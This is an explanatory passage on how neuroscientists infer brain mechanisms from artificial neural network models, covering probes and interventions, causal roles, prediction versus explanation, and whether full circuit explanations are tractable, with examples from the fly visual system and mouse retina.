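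Harder tasks may make networks more alike in some respects but not others. Yamins and Nayebi cite Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar but their weights more different. A match on a hard task may therefore support a claim about dynamics but provide little evidence about the connections that produce them.

Networks can solve simple laboratory tasks in many different ways. The networks in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* solved standard neuroscience tasks without the fixed points that ordinary training produces. Cao and Yamins recommend starting with hard, natural tasks instead of the simplest version, although they accept that this can make experiments harder to control.

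### From information to use, and from relevance to role

Hu and colleagues break the inference from a finding to a mechanism into steps that each need their own evidence. They begin with measurement, because activation patching, for example, can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output. Researchers should also treat their choice of what to study, such as single neurons, features or population patterns, as a hypothesis. In prefrontal cortex, a decoder can still read task variables from the population after researchers exclude the neurons individually selective for them, so a search limited to those neurons would miss information carried by the rest.

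The next step is to show that the system uses the information it contains. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare a successful probe to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might manage this, but the pond does nothing with the word. They hold that to represent something, a pattern of activity must carry information about it, influence behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and be capable of being wrong.

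A probe tests only whether the pattern carries the information. Hu and colleagues recommend interventions like the one on the Othello model to find out whether the pattern also influences behaviour. Trials on which the animal makes a mistake could help test whether the pattern can misrepresent the stimulus. If a pattern represents rightward motion, it should sometimes appear when the animal mistakes leftward motion for rightward.

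An intervention of this kind shows that a component is causally relevant, but several roles could produce the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a T4 cell's response is 10 for motion in its preferred direction and 2 for motion in the opposite direction. If Mi4 cancels responses to the opposite direction, silencing it might change the responses to 10 and 8. If Mi4 reduces all of T4's responses by the same proportion, silencing it might change them to 15 and 3. An experimenter who tested only the opposite direction would see an increase in both cases. Hu and colleagues ask for predictions derived from a stated operation, which would lead the experimenter to test both directions.

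Researchers then have to work out how the roles depend on one another and which parts of the explanation hold when conditions change. Hu and colleagues cite language models in which the same algorithm persisted across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. If the same is true of a network model, the hypothesis researchers test in the animal should be the algorithm rather than a list of units.

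Even after all these steps, Hu and colleagues would treat M as only a hypothesis about the animal until independent evidence supports it. The strychnine experiment on the mouse retina provides such evidence because its result did not depend on the Stanford network or the attribution analysis.

### Prediction and explanation

Researchers could avoid the argument by giving up claims about mechanism and judging models only by how well they predict. Brain-Score, for example, ranks models by how well they predict neural responses. Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that a model's predictive accuracy trades off against the understanding it gives, so researchers who favor one lose some of the other.

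*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, argues that prediction cannot wholly replace explanation. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm could use the headaches to predict which patients will improve. But its predictions would fail if the headaches were treated, because that should not change the patients' other symptoms. The essay describes a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds under such interventions.

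On this account, the disagreement is partly about which interventions a model has to predict. Digital twins of visual cortex have correctly predicted responses to images that researchers designed to test the models, which are interventions on the stimulus. Predicting the effect of silencing a cell type is a different test, which the whole-brain model of Shiu and colleagues mostly passed for feeding. The essay adds that researchers have to measure and manipulate a system's parts to find out which predictions hold.

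Cao and Yamins would call some successful predictors explanatory, partly because they are asking why the brain has a feature rather than which circuits produce it. On their account, the early visual area V1 responds as it does because later areas need its output to recognise objects. Explaining a feature by the task that shaped it can be correct even if the network and the brain produce that feature with different circuits, so it does not establish M.

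### Whether full circuit explanations are out of reach

*Trading places* also reports that, in the worst case, the number of silencing experiments needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and that even approximate understanding is intractable. This can happen when cells are redundant, because an experimenter who doesn't know which cells can replace one another may have to silence a huge number of combinations. Flyvis has 604 classes of connection, which have $2^{604}$, or about $10^{182}$, possible subsets.

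Worst-case results describe the hardest circuits that could exist, and real ones may be easier to find. The search for the fly's walking circuit, for example, often arrived at the same three neurons. But a complete account of the circuit would also have to include the inhibitory neurons that can take over from I1, one of the three.

Neuroscientists can also aim for less than a complete account. An experimenter with two specific hypotheses needs only an experiment for which the two predict different results, and He and colleagues showed that directly setting one hidden unit a single time can be enough. In the fly's visual system, for example, recordings from TmY4 could test Seung's prediction against that of flyvis even if the rest of the optic lobe remained unexplained.
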